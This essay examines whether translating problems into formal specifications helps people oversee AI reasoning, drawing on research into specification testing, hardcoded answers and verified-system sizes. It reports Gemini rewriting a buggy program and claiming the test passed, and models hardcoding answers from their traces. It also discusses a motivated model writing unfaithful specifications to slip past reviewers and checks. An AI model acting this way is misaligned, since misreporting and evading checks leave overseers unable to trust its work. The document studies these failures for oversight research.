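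The model can also fail by verifying a different program from the one it was given. Dougherty and a co-author gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked for a test of it. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported that the test had passed. A model asked for a proof may similarly simplify complicated code and prove the simple version correct, in which case the proof misses any bug in the complicated part.

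A stricter statement can prevent some of this, but it is longer. A theorem about a program in C may have to describe the compiler, the chip and perhaps the reactor the program controls, and reviewing that description can be as hard as reviewing the code. Dougherty and a co-author still work on formal verification despite this. They want better ways to find out what users mean and to test whether a formal version behaves like the original.

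### Is anything gained?

These arguments support a weak thesis, that formalization always leaves something no proof can check. They also support a much stronger thesis, that formalization gains nothing because what is left is as hard to check as the original problem.

The regress is enough to establish the weak thesis. Helwer (2018) accepts that thesis in *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, where he calls the gap between mind and world "fundamentally unbridgeable", but he still thinks writing specifications is far better than starting to code from a vague memory of a good idea.

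The regress doesn't support the strong thesis, because it applies no matter how much is left unchecked. The one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and the 7,000-page requirements document that a client might hand to Galois both leave an informal step, although a person can check the first in minutes.

Free-form reasoning also has an informal step, because a model has to understand a problem before it can reason about it in any language. Let u be the chance that the model misunderstands the problem, d the chance that it makes a mistake in a free-form deduction, and e the chance that it writes the specification wrongly despite understanding the problem. If these errors are independent and any one makes the result wrong, free-form reasoning succeeds with probability (1 − u)(1 − d) and translation with probability (1 − u)(1 − e).

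The table uses invented values, with u at 10% and e at 5%.

| Chance of a deduction error (d) | Free-form reasoning succeeds | Translation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 86% |
| 8% | 83% | 86% |
| 2% | 88% | 86% |

Misunderstanding lowers both columns equally, so translation neither creates that risk nor moves it. Translation replaces d with e, so it helps whenever e is smaller than d. The critics have shown that no proof can establish that u and e are zero. To defend the strong thesis, they would have to show by experiment that e is usually at least as large as d.

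They could also argue that d hardly matters. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten researchers who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. She also wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, which was Smith's point. If u causes nearly all the harm, even a perfect solver prevents little of it. But Leveson was describing software that people had usually written and tested with care, so coding errors were probably already rare. Language models make many more mistakes in long deductions, so a solver has more to fix.

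### A proof beside a wrong statement

Translation can still leave people worse off if a proof makes them less careful. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" but still doesn't know how reliable the program is or what happens when it goes beyond its limits. They called this danger the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe that a system can't fail, the more safeguards they remove, and the worse it fails when it does.

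Their only evidence was the example of Euclid, a programming language made for verification. Its designers had written that they made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. This shows that experts can plan that way, but not how often people do. McCarthy thought that much of the added confidence was deserved, even with the methods of 1989.

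The table can show when the effect would matter. Suppose a reviewer who reads free-form reasoning catches half of the model's misunderstandings, while a reviewer who sees a valid proof doesn't look for any. When d is 8%, free-form reasoning now succeeds 87% of the time and translation still 86%, so translation no longer has an advantage. When d is 30%, translation remains well ahead, at 86% against 67%. The risk is therefore greatest for problems with short deductions, where there are few errors for a proof to prevent.

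Whether translation shrinks the unchecked part also depends on which other safeguards people keep. At Thule, the last safeguard was people who could disbelieve the computer. By 1985, designers were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch, too fast for anyone to intervene, and a proof of correctness could have made such systems look safe.

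## The view that it helps only if translations can be tested

Some researchers accept that translation moves the problem but still favor translating. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, write that turning a user's wishes into a formal specification "only relocates the trust problem", then look for ways to test the specification. On this view, translation helps if, and only if, people can check the result more easily than the AI's original reasoning.

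Let d again be the chance of a mistake in a free-form deduction, and e the chance of a wrong translation. Suppose reviewers catch a fraction c of the mistaken deductions, and reviewers or automatic tests catch a fraction t of the wrong translations. Unnoticed mistakes then remain in d(1 − c) of the free-form results and e(1 − t) of the translated ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Wrong | Share of those caught | Wrong and unnoticed |
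|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Translation that is easy to test | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Translation that is hard to test | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

A translator that makes more mistakes can be safer than one that makes fewer, if tests find most of its mistakes and nobody notices the other's.

Taken literally, the "only if" is too strong, because translation also helps when e is far below d, even if nobody can spot a bad translation. But if nobody can tell good translations from bad, nobody knows how large e is, so a supervisor has no grounds for relying on translation.

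### From a single test to a full specification

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives the fullest statement of this view in *Intent Formalization* (2026). His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A model asked for code will write it for one of these readings, and the code will look fine either way.

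Lahiri describes a range of specifications. The simplest is a single test, for example that a particular list should give [1, 3, 4]. A code contract is a condition that the program checks whenever it runs, such as that every number in the result appears exactly once in the input. A logical contract puts such conditions in a language like Dafny, and a verifier tries to prove that they hold for every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in a specialized language, and a compiler can generate the program from them. In one project, AI agents translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and a verified compiler generated the programs that read those formats.

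According to Lahiri, people don't have to formalize everything. They can start with the points a model is most likely to misread and add more where reliability matters. This suits code checking, since even a partial specification can catch some bugs. A translate-then-execute system can leave out less, because its solver works only from the specification. A missing fact can change the answer, as it did when the model left out that Harry is a person. Still, a few light tests can check a full specification.

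### How to test a specification

Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Tests can only stand in for the user's judgement, by checking whether the specification accepts right behaviour and rejects wrong behaviour. Lahiri calls these properties soundness and completeness, but Dai and colleagues use the two words the other way round, so the plain descriptions avoid confusion.

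The lab rule "Staff may enter only if they have been trained" allows three of the four combinations of training and entry, forbidding only entry without training. The table compares this text with the faithful specification, the reversed one, one that makes training both required and sufficient ("↔" means "if and only if"), and a vacuous one that is always true.

| Situation | Text | MayEnter → Trained | Trained → MayEnter | MayEnter ↔ Trained | Always true |
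|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, may enter | Allows | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Untrained, may not enter | Allows | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Trained, may not enter | Allows | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Untrained, may enter | Forbids | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Most people would probably try the top two situations first, but all four specifications pass those tests, so they can't distinguish between them. The bottom two are enough to identify the faithful specification. Someone still has to fill in the column for the text, but they can do this without knowing logic, by judging concrete cases such as whether the lab could turn away a trained person.

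In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) automated the procedure for Dafny. His tool takes a test with a known correct output and uses the verifier to check whether the specification accepts that output. It then alters the output in up to five ways and measures what fraction of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

GPT-4 wrote one specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The specification accepted that and rejected [6], but it also accepted [4] alone, because it required everything in the result to be in both lists but didn't require the result to include every shared element. Human reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it rejected only 60% of the altered outputs. Changing one "only if" arrow to "if and only if" fixes it.

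The tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its simple method of reading Dafny files failed on some of the rest, and others used recursive definitions or claims of existence that the verifier couldn't evaluate for concrete inputs. On those 64, the scores mostly agreed with the human labels, though at least three specifications labeled "strong" turned out to be too weak. In a few other cases, the specification failed because the test was wrong. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25. Tests therefore need checking too, which fits the critics' regress argument, but far more people can spot an arithmetic error in a test than a wrong implication arrow in a specification.

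### The early evidence

Lahiri's best evidence that people can do this kind of checking comes from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. In their system, TiCoder, a model writes several candidate programs and several tests. The system runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, scoring each test as

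size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group.

The user says whether the test matches what they meant, and the system discards programs that conflict with the answer. If the four lab specifications were the candidates, all four would give the same result for the top two situations in the table and would split two against two on the bottom two. The system would ask about the bottom two first, because either answer would rule out two candidates.

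Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort. In a larger simulation, accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but a reference program stood in for the user and always answered correctly. Both experiments used short benchmark problems and models that are now old.

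Lahiri also reports that generated postconditions, conditions that must hold after a function runs, caught one in eight real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. This figure comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). It also describes older models, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat. The researchers generated 33,600 postconditions, which caught 64 of 525 bugs, or 12.2%, when results from both models and two kinds of prompt were pooled. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47 bugs, or 9%.

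A postcondition counted as catching a bug only if it passed every test on the repaired program and failed a test on the faulty one. A programmer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired program to compare with. Even in the best combination, only 39% of single attempts compiled and passed the tests on the repaired code, so the programmer would have to work out which failures came from a bug and which from a bad postcondition. The study shows that models can write useful specifications, but it does not show how a user would recognize them.

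More recent work has made the method cheaper and somewhat stronger. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) caught 80 of 726 Defects4J bugs, about 11%, with a small model that costs far less to run than GPT-4o. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) let a model try out and revise its postconditions, and on another benchmark caught roughly 1.4 to 2.1 times as many bugs as the method of Endres and colleagues. The model revised its postconditions using feedback from an existing program, its tests and deliberately broken versions of it, none of which a user with only a description in words would have.

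### The missing tools

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an agenda for auditing AI with formal methods, depends on being able to test translations. Its author, Max von Hippel, calls easier specification a "missing primitive" and says the programme is probably untenable without it. He accepts that tools for easier specification would only move the problem, but they are still worth having if they move it somewhere people can test.

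In *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* (von Hippel, Henniger and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors describe what such tools might look like. A program could generate varied examples of how software behaves, ask a person which are good and which are bad, and infer a specification from the answers. Agents could also read existing code and propose properties. He and his co-authors don't expect well-intentioned AI to make this unnecessary. They point out that an engineering manager and a product manager can disagree without either having bad values, so shared values don't settle every design question.

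Von Hippel is also less optimistic than people who think engineers can make specification easy by choosing the right system boundaries. One reader gave the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI agents. Von Hippel replied that a sandbox that was easy to specify would have to forbid all web access. AI companies would never use it because they want to train their models to browse the web.

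In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods spent a week on these problems at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues), records that they couldn't agree on what counts as a specification, and that the field has no shared definition of a good one. Testing can also take a lot of work. Pamela Zave, a participant, said that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks exists only to validate it.

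Another participant, Mauricio Castillo-Effen, had given people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. In his preliminary results, the agents produced well-formed documents but settled details too early and let mistakes build on each other. He called these documents "specifictions".

The seminar's working groups differed on whether language models should do the testing. One group strongly rejected using them for verification and wanted them only to generate and explain specifications. It worried about bias when the same model writes both the code and the specification. Another group listed model judges among the promising approaches.

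### Five conditions

The case for translation as an aid to oversight depends on five conditions, each of which could turn out to be false. Lahiri, von Hippel and the Dagstuhl participants don't set out a common list of requirements.

1. The solver produces the answer. This fails if the model settles the answer in its reasoning trace and then writes a specification that merely hands it back.
2. The specification stays short. This fails if reviewing it, with every definition it relies on, takes as much work as reviewing the reasoning it replaces.
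3. People can judge whether it is faithful. This fails if reviewers approve unfaithful specifications about as often as faithful ones.
4. Some check can find errors without sharing the translator's mistakes. This fails if the check tends to pass the same translations that the translator got wrong.
5. All this still holds when the translator would gain by mistranslating. This fails if a model that benefits from a certain answer can write an unfaithful specification that gets past both the reviewers and the checks.

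Meeting one condition well can partly make up for falling short on another. If automatic checks are good enough, it matters less whether people can read the formulas, and a long specification may be acceptable if a few well-chosen test cases expose its faults.

People who work with proof checkers have reason to reject the condition about the solver. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter where the model found it, so Miranda doesn't need to care what the model wrote beforehand, as long as someone checks the theorem's statement. This argument is weaker for the lab problem, where the model also writes the facts and can slip its conclusion in among them.

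They accept that specifications should be short, and their best example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Brevity matters less to Dalrymple and colleagues, who value a world model for making assumptions explicit even when it is long. De Millo and colleagues thought specifications for real software are usually not short. Von Hippel and colleagues partly agree, because a theorem in mathematics is typically compact, while a theorem about software has to describe the whole codebase. Lahiri is more hopeful, because one well-chosen property of a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for its separate functions.

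Miranda's argument works only if people can judge a specification, because that is almost the only job he leaves them. Galois would object that people often haven't settled what they intend, so they have nothing to compare the specification with. At Dagstuhl, a group led by Zave called it a bad idea for non-experts to build formal models of a field with AI help, because they can't evaluate what the AI gives them.

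Hardly anyone on either side disputes the need for independent checks. De Millo and colleagues asked for independence in 1979, and researchers now try to build it into their methods. Dai and colleagues have a model write each specification in two formal languages with deliberately different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. Smith's argument suggests a limit to both methods, because if the original text omits something relevant, such as the moon in his example, every version of it will too.

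The condition about a translator with something to gain matters most to people who want formal methods to contain an AI they don't trust. Von Hippel says a main advantage of his programme is that it works whatever the model's goals are. In the version Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, a person writes the specification, so the AI has no chance to mistranslate it, whereas a translate-then-execute system gives the AI that chance. Lahiri's tests may not be enough here, because he wants the altered outputs to resemble natural mistakes, and a model with a motive could look for an error the tests would miss. Von Hippel and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which a smaller, more controllable model helps people write the specification, and the powerful model writes only the code and the proof.

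## Whether the model has already solved the problem before it translates

The case for translation depends on the solver working out the answer. If a reasoning model has already solved the problem in its trace and the specification only repeats that answer, the supervisor is relying on free-form reasoning without knowing it.

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) read 160 traces from two reasoning models that had been asked to write programs. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces dealt mainly with the code. In the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, and some of its programs contained only the finished answer.

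### How often models solve the problem first

In a follow-up, Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 traces and the programs that followed them. They needed complete traces, which closed models such as Claude and Gemini don't provide, so they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The results may not hold for the strongest models.

Each model received 100 problems from each of four collections: finding a free slot in several calendars, planning a day of meetings around a city, solving logic grid puzzles, and stacking blocks. GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote programs for every problem in two kinds of language, declarative and imperative, and DeepSeek used only one. A declarative program states what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver, which was Z3 or a planner. An imperative program, written in plain Python, spells out the steps of the search. The Python and Z3 prompts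 included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

The researchers counted a paragraph as solving if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns, for example by noting that a certain half-hour on Monday suits everyone. Restating the data or working out what a constraint means did not count. A model judge labelled the paragraphs, and its labels matched a human's independent labels on 103 of 110. The checks on how programs used the traces were weaker, because they covered 60 programs and the human saw the judge's evidence before deciding on 40 of them.

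Solving appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the solving paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. The effort also grew with problem size, from about 3,900 tokens per trace in the smallest third of the meeting-planning problems to about 11,000 in the largest third, although a solver is meant to take over that kind of search.

Most of this work was redundant, because the program usually computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (about 9%) took some or all of their answer from the trace.

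### Three ways to inherit an answer

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Two seatings work, Ann-Bob-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob. The table shows what the program might do if the model has already settled on Ann-Bob-Cy in its trace. The last two columns give the experiment's results.

| Kind of program | What it does in the seating problem | Programs | Right when the trace's answer was wrong |
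|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1, then searches for the other two chairs | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches all seatings, in an order that reaches "Ann, Bob, Cy" first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches all seatings under the two rules | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

In one real case of hardcoding, GPT-OSS worked out in its trace when to leave Nob Hill to meet Robert at the Presidio at 11:15. Its program contained only the finished itinerary and a command to print it, so although the interpreter ran the program correctly, it had nothing to compute.

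A partly fixed program still leaves the solver something to compute. In the seating problem, the model may reason that only Ann can have chair 1 and write that in as a fact. This is correct and saves the solver some work. If the model had written chair 2 by mistake, the solver would have found no seating that obeys the rules. Sometimes the model has to work out the consequences of a rule before translating, because the planning language PDDL cannot express certain numerical rules.

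Steering is mostly harmless. Every seating the program can return has passed both rules, so the trace only influences which valid answer comes out.

All 47 hardcoded programs came from GPT-OSS writing Python, 40 of them for meeting planning, so the rate is weak evidence about other models. It can be far higher. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) had Gemini-2.0-Flash answer questions by writing programs, and on problems suited to computation, more than half of the programs had the answer written in. In one, the model counted objects in a picture in the program's comments, set two variables to 2 and 1, and had Python add them to get 3, but the correct answer was 1. Gemini-2.0-Flash is an older model without a separate reasoning trace, so it could work through the problem only in the program itself.

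### When the trace is wrong

When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs was right, but 27 of the 84 independent programs (32%) were. In those 27 cases, the solver corrected a mistake that free-form reasoning would have passed on, which is the benefit translation is supposed to bring. Across all four kinds, the program corrected 30 of 118 wrong answers, about a quarter.

But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some subtle copying. A more ordinary explanation is that the model misread the problem and used that misreading in both the trace and the program. For instance, a model that reads the lab rule backwards will admit Bo both in its trace and through the solver. So a supervisor should not treat the solver as a second opinion when it agrees with the trace.

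Checking a program's output doesn't show how the program got its answer. When the trace's answer was right, all four kinds of program were right at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded programs passed. To tell them apart, someone has to read the program or run it again with different data. If Robert's hours changed, the hardcoded program would still print the same itinerary.

### Warnings and placeholders

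The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to solve the problem before translating it. Amonkar and colleagues tried two warnings, each with a worked example of good and bad reasoning about a wage problem. Solving fell from 20% of the average trace to about 15%, with no change in accuracy. GPT-OSS's hardcoded meeting programs fell from 40 to 0 under one warning and to 1 under the other. Its partly fixed meeting programs, in which the model did not print the itinerary but still chose the order of the friends in its trace, went from 11 to 15 under the first warning and to 7 under the second.

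Putting five problems into one prompt made the model write less of everything, but the share of its writing spent on solving barely changed, and accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points.

Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder, so a calendar problem might say that Person2 is busy on Day1 from T3 to T2. They shuffled the placeholders' numbers, so T2 could be later than T3. The program received the real values only when it ran. A model can still write the rule that a meeting must not overlap with anyone's appointments, but it can't find a free slot without knowing when the appointments are.

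The number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python, where accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, partly because the model could no longer copy wrong answers from its trace. But Qwen produced 54% more reasoning per problem. In the longest of its traces, the extra text dealt with unusual values the program might receive, such as an appointment ending at 24:00.

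The researchers tested placeholders with two models on the calendar and meeting problems, where the values are easy to separate from the rules, which isn't true of many problems. In the lab example, replacing "Bo" with "Person1" hides nothing important, because the answer depends on the direction of the rule, and the model has to see the rule to translate it. For a free-form request, someone would also have to pick out the values first, which is itself a small translation task.

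Some mathematical questions can't be fully translated until the model proposes an answer. *Conjecturing* (2025), a paper on this step in formal mathematics, gives the example of finding the real roots of x² − 4x, and points out that without the answer, the Lean statement has hypotheses but no conclusion to prove. The model has to propose the roots, 0 and 4, to complete the statement. Using an answer it reached before finishing the translation does little harm here, because Lean rejects a proof of a wrong answer. But Lean would still accept a proof that 0 is a root, which is true but incomplete, so a person has to check that the statement asks for all the roots.

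### Checks and training

Where the values can't be hidden, developers can check the finished program for answers the model had already worked out. Stein and colleagues' system inspects each program for faults such as a hardcoded answer and sends it back for revision. This cut the number of such programs by up to 75.6%. On the 1,138 problems where the system replaced a hardcoded answer, accuracy rose by only 5.2 points, so many of the original answers were already right.

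Another option is to train models to do most of their reasoning in code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes models that finish a derivation in prose and run code only to confirm it, or that copy a wrong number from their prose into the code, where the interpreter can't detect the error. Hwang, Lee and Kang trained a small model to write one short plan and then do everything else in code. It averaged 78.1% on competition maths problems, against 73.8% for a model that was built on the same base but alternates between prose and code.

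They also report that 99.2% of its final answers appeared somewhere in the interpreter's output, compared with 88.4% and 74.3% for two other systems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that prints a number from the plan would pass the same test, as would all of GPT-OSS's hardcoded itineraries.

### Describing a solution or programming the search

The choice of language affects how much solving the model does itself. In the experiments of Amonkar and colleagues, the model did more solving with Python than with Z3 or PDDL in all four collections. The gap was widest for meeting planning, where solving took up 38% of the average trace in Python and 18% in Z3. With Z3, the solver chooses the order in which to meet the friends. In Python, the model has to program that search, and it often begins by trying out orders in its trace. The gap for block stacking is harder to interpret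 because the PDDL prompt included a reference file that the Python prompt didn't.

This favours declarative languages, but models are worse at writing them. Of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs for meeting planning, 71 produced no output, mostly because they called functions that Z3 doesn't have. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues found that Python beat Z3 in 15 of 24 combinations of model and problem collection. Solving the problem directly also beat writing a program of either kind in 15 of the 24.

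In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often a program returns an answer and how often a returned answer is right, which a single accuracy score combines. They gave three models 100 scheduling, packing and routing problems, each with many sets of input values. The models wrote plain Python, Python that called the constraint solver OR-Tools, or MiniZinc, a purely declarative language, run with the same solver. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex follow.

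| Language | Returned an answer | Answered correctly | Share of returned answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| MiniZinc | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |

For all three models, Python with OR-Tools solved the most problems and MiniZinc's answers were the most reliable. About one in five answers from plain Python was wrong, compared with about one in thirteen from MiniZinc. A supervisor may prefer a system that often fails to answer over one that is often wrong without warning. The comparison may overstate MiniZinc's reliability, though, since the problems it left unanswered were probably harder than average.

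Hardcoding an answer wouldn't have worked in this study, because each program had to handle many sets of values that it received only when it ran, but the programs still gave wrong answers. Wang and colleagues audited the 12 problems that accounted for most of the impossible solutions from OR-Tools programs, and every case they audited was a mistranslation. In one problem, a buyer needs to visit only some of the markets, but a model wrote the familiar rule that the route must pass through all of them. Hiding the values stops a model from copying an answer, but the model can still mistranslate the problem.

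It also doesn't stop a model from adding its own conclusions to a program, if they don't depend on particular values. When Wang and colleagues asked for faster programs, the models sometimes added limits on the solution that they hadn't proved. These limits were usually correct for GPT-5.3-Codex but often wrong for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 83.9% to 67.8% when it was asked for speed.

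### What "follows from the steps" still means

Lyu and colleagues valued translation because the answer must follow from the written steps. This is true of every program in these experiments, even the hardcoded ones, since a program that only prints an itinerary does produce that itinerary. But the guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose the steps.

One trace that Amonkar and colleagues reproduce shows how an answer can influence a specification without being copied into it. Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30, which could mean that the meeting must start by 9:30 or end by then. GPT-OSS first found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only free slot. It then referred back to that result and chose the stricter reading, writing "We'll enforce meeting end <= 9:30 to be safe." The judge labelled the program independent, and both readings give the same slot because another participant is busy at 9:30.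 In a different calendar, the choice of reading could have decided the answer, and the solver's output would have appeared to confirm the slot GPT-OSS had already found. GPT-OSS had no incentive to favour a particular slot here, but a model that did have one could skew its translation in the same way.

Once a person has checked the theorem's statement, it doesn't matter where the proof came from. But the proof then supports only the statement, not the original argument for it, which may be quite different from the proof.

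*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one, which is absurd. A much shorter Lean proof matches the triangle to its own mirror image, which shows that the sides are equal. Lean accepts both proofs and treats them as interchangeable, although the short one uses none of Euclid's steps.

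This matters when a supervisor wants to know whether an AI's stated reasons are sound. Mao and colleagues took an AI-written proof of another of Euclid's theorems, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The theorem is true, but the proof falsely claimed that a certain angle is a right angle. A system that looked for any valid proof would have found one and missed the false claim. Their system translated the argument sentence by sentence and proved that the claim was wrong. The method also found 52 gaps in the first three books of the *Elements*, including two places where the English edition cites the wrong proposition.

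A proof can compile without following the original argument this closely. *ProofFlow* (2025) notes that a new step in Lean can usually draw on everything before it, so a formal step may rest on different premises from the sentence it translates. Mao and colleagues set five conditions. The segments must cover the whole text, each must make a single claim, and each formal claim must mean what the sentence means. The claims must also keep their original order, and every proposition that a sentence cites must appear before the step that relies on it. Scripts can check the coverage, order and citations. Experts have to judge whether each segment makes a single claim and whether its formal version keeps the meaning, so they still have to check the translation of every sentence in the proof.

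## Whether specifications stay short once their definitions are counted

Even if a solver does all the deduction, people still have to check the text it starts from. The case for translation depends on this text being short. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because it needs only whole numbers and powers. Most specifications, however, use terms that someone first has to define.

### What belongs to a specification

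The lab rule itself is just as short: MayEnter(x) → Trained(x). But if the lab counts people as trained only when they hold a certificate issued by an approved provider in the past year, the formal version also needs lines for certificates, dates and providers. A mistake in any of those lines can let the wrong person in, even though the rule is right.

A reader has to count the headline statement, every definition it uses and the definitions behind those. Axioms count too, because a proof may rest on an assumption that the reader would reject. If the statement is about a program, the count also includes descriptions of the programming language, the chip and perhaps the physical plant the program controls. For a legal question, it includes a description of the law. Proofs and the lemmas that appear only inside them don't count, because the proof checker checks them.

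### The Pythagorean theorem in Lean

In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) use a published Lean version of Euclid's geometry to show how much a single theorem depends on. They sort the material into layers, with the Pythagorean theorem at the top. The last column below, added here, shows which parts a reader has to check.

| Layer | Contents | Does a reader have to check it? |
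|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The Pythagorean theorem | Yes |
| Tools | Notation that makes statements readable | Yes, because the line's meaning depends on it |
| Tools | Lemmas and proof commands | No, Lean checks the proofs |
| Definitions | Angles, triangles and other compound notions | Yes, if the theorem uses them |
| Primitives | Points, relations such as "on the same side of a line", and their axioms | Yes |

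The bottom layer needs the most care. "On the same side" has no definition here, so its meaning comes entirely from the axioms, and a bad axiom could let Lean accept false theorems. The visible line therefore depends on a small theory of plane geometry. That theory is familiar, and many other theorems use the same definitions. Newer mathematics is harder to check because it often needs its own definitions, as OpenAI's results from August 2026 did.

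A single added axiom can also take a lot of explaining. The Ethereum Foundation describes a Lean verification of SP1, a virtual machine that runs programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. One of its assumptions is this line:

`axiom mprotect_disabled : public_value () 151 = 0`

Value 151 is a flag that controls whether SP1's own memory protection is on. For every instruction, SP1 requires that

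(is_real − is_trusted) × (flag − 1) = 0.

If the flag is 0, the second factor is −1, so is_trusted must equal is_real, and SP1 must look up every executed instruction in the program's table. If the flag is 1, the second factor is 0 and the equation holds for any value of is_trusted. The axiom therefore limits the proof to SP1 with memory protection off. The restriction may be sensible, and a reader might guess it from the axiom's name, but they need the equation to see what it changes.

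### Measured sizes

Three well-documented systems show how these parts add up. seL4 is the core of an operating system, CompCert is a C compiler, and xv6 is a small operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6 with AI agents in 102 days, as described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The figures for seL4 and CompCert date from 2009, and all sizes are in lines.

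| System | Code | Specification | Specification ÷ code | Whole proof development ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 4,900 | 0.6 | 41 |
| CompCert | 5,900 | 4,200 | 0.7 | 10 |
| xv6, without the chip description | 6,657 | 4,627 | 0.7 | 345 |
| xv6, with the chip description | 6,657 | 25,839 | 3.9 | 62 |

The projects counted different things, and a line of C is not equivalent to a line of logic, so only large differences in length mean much. Still, the specifications are far shorter than the proofs, but not much shorter than the code.

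Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 kernel, says its proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. A reader can skip the proof but still needs to read the specification, which describes what the kernel should do in 4,900 lines. The C code takes about 15,000 lines when translated into the same notation, so the specification is about a third as long. It is also simpler. For example, the code uses priority queues to decide which task runs next, while the specification lets the kernel pick any task that is ready.

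A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the original program should, so checking a C compiler requires a written definition of what C programs mean. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on the C compiler CompCert, explains for ETAPS, a European software research association, that this definition is part of the specification and needs validating too. CompCert uses 4,200 lines to define the source language, the target language and several languages in between. A reader checking the specification needs only the first two, along with shared definitions of memory and machine arithmetic. The source language definition takes 1,100 lines.

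The main xv6 theorem covers what may appear on the console when a user types certain commands. After "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their proof assistant, Rocq, list every definition that the theorem depends on. It included 630 of their own definitions, totaling 4,627 lines, and a 21,212-line description of a RISC-V processor. About a third of the 4,627 lines describe the permitted output, and most of the rest describe memory and devices.

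Even so, the theorem doesn't require the system to print anything, so a machine that does nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule that out by running xv6 and watching it print.

### What realism costs

The seL4 specification looks short partly because the proof assumes that much else is correct. NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012) lists these assumptions, which include the correctness of the compiler, the chip, the handling of caches, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code.

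Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to assume that the chip matches its description. But they didn't have to trust the compiler, because they verified the finished machine code. Their proof also covers the assembly code, the start-up code and the kernel's handling of caches. They found that xv6 didn't clear the processor's instruction cache before running a new program, so a core could execute leftover instructions from an old one. They also found that the start-up code didn't switch on a hardware feature the kernel needed, which nobody had noticed because the only emulator used for testing switched it on by default. A proof that assumed correct start-up code and caches would have missed both bugs.

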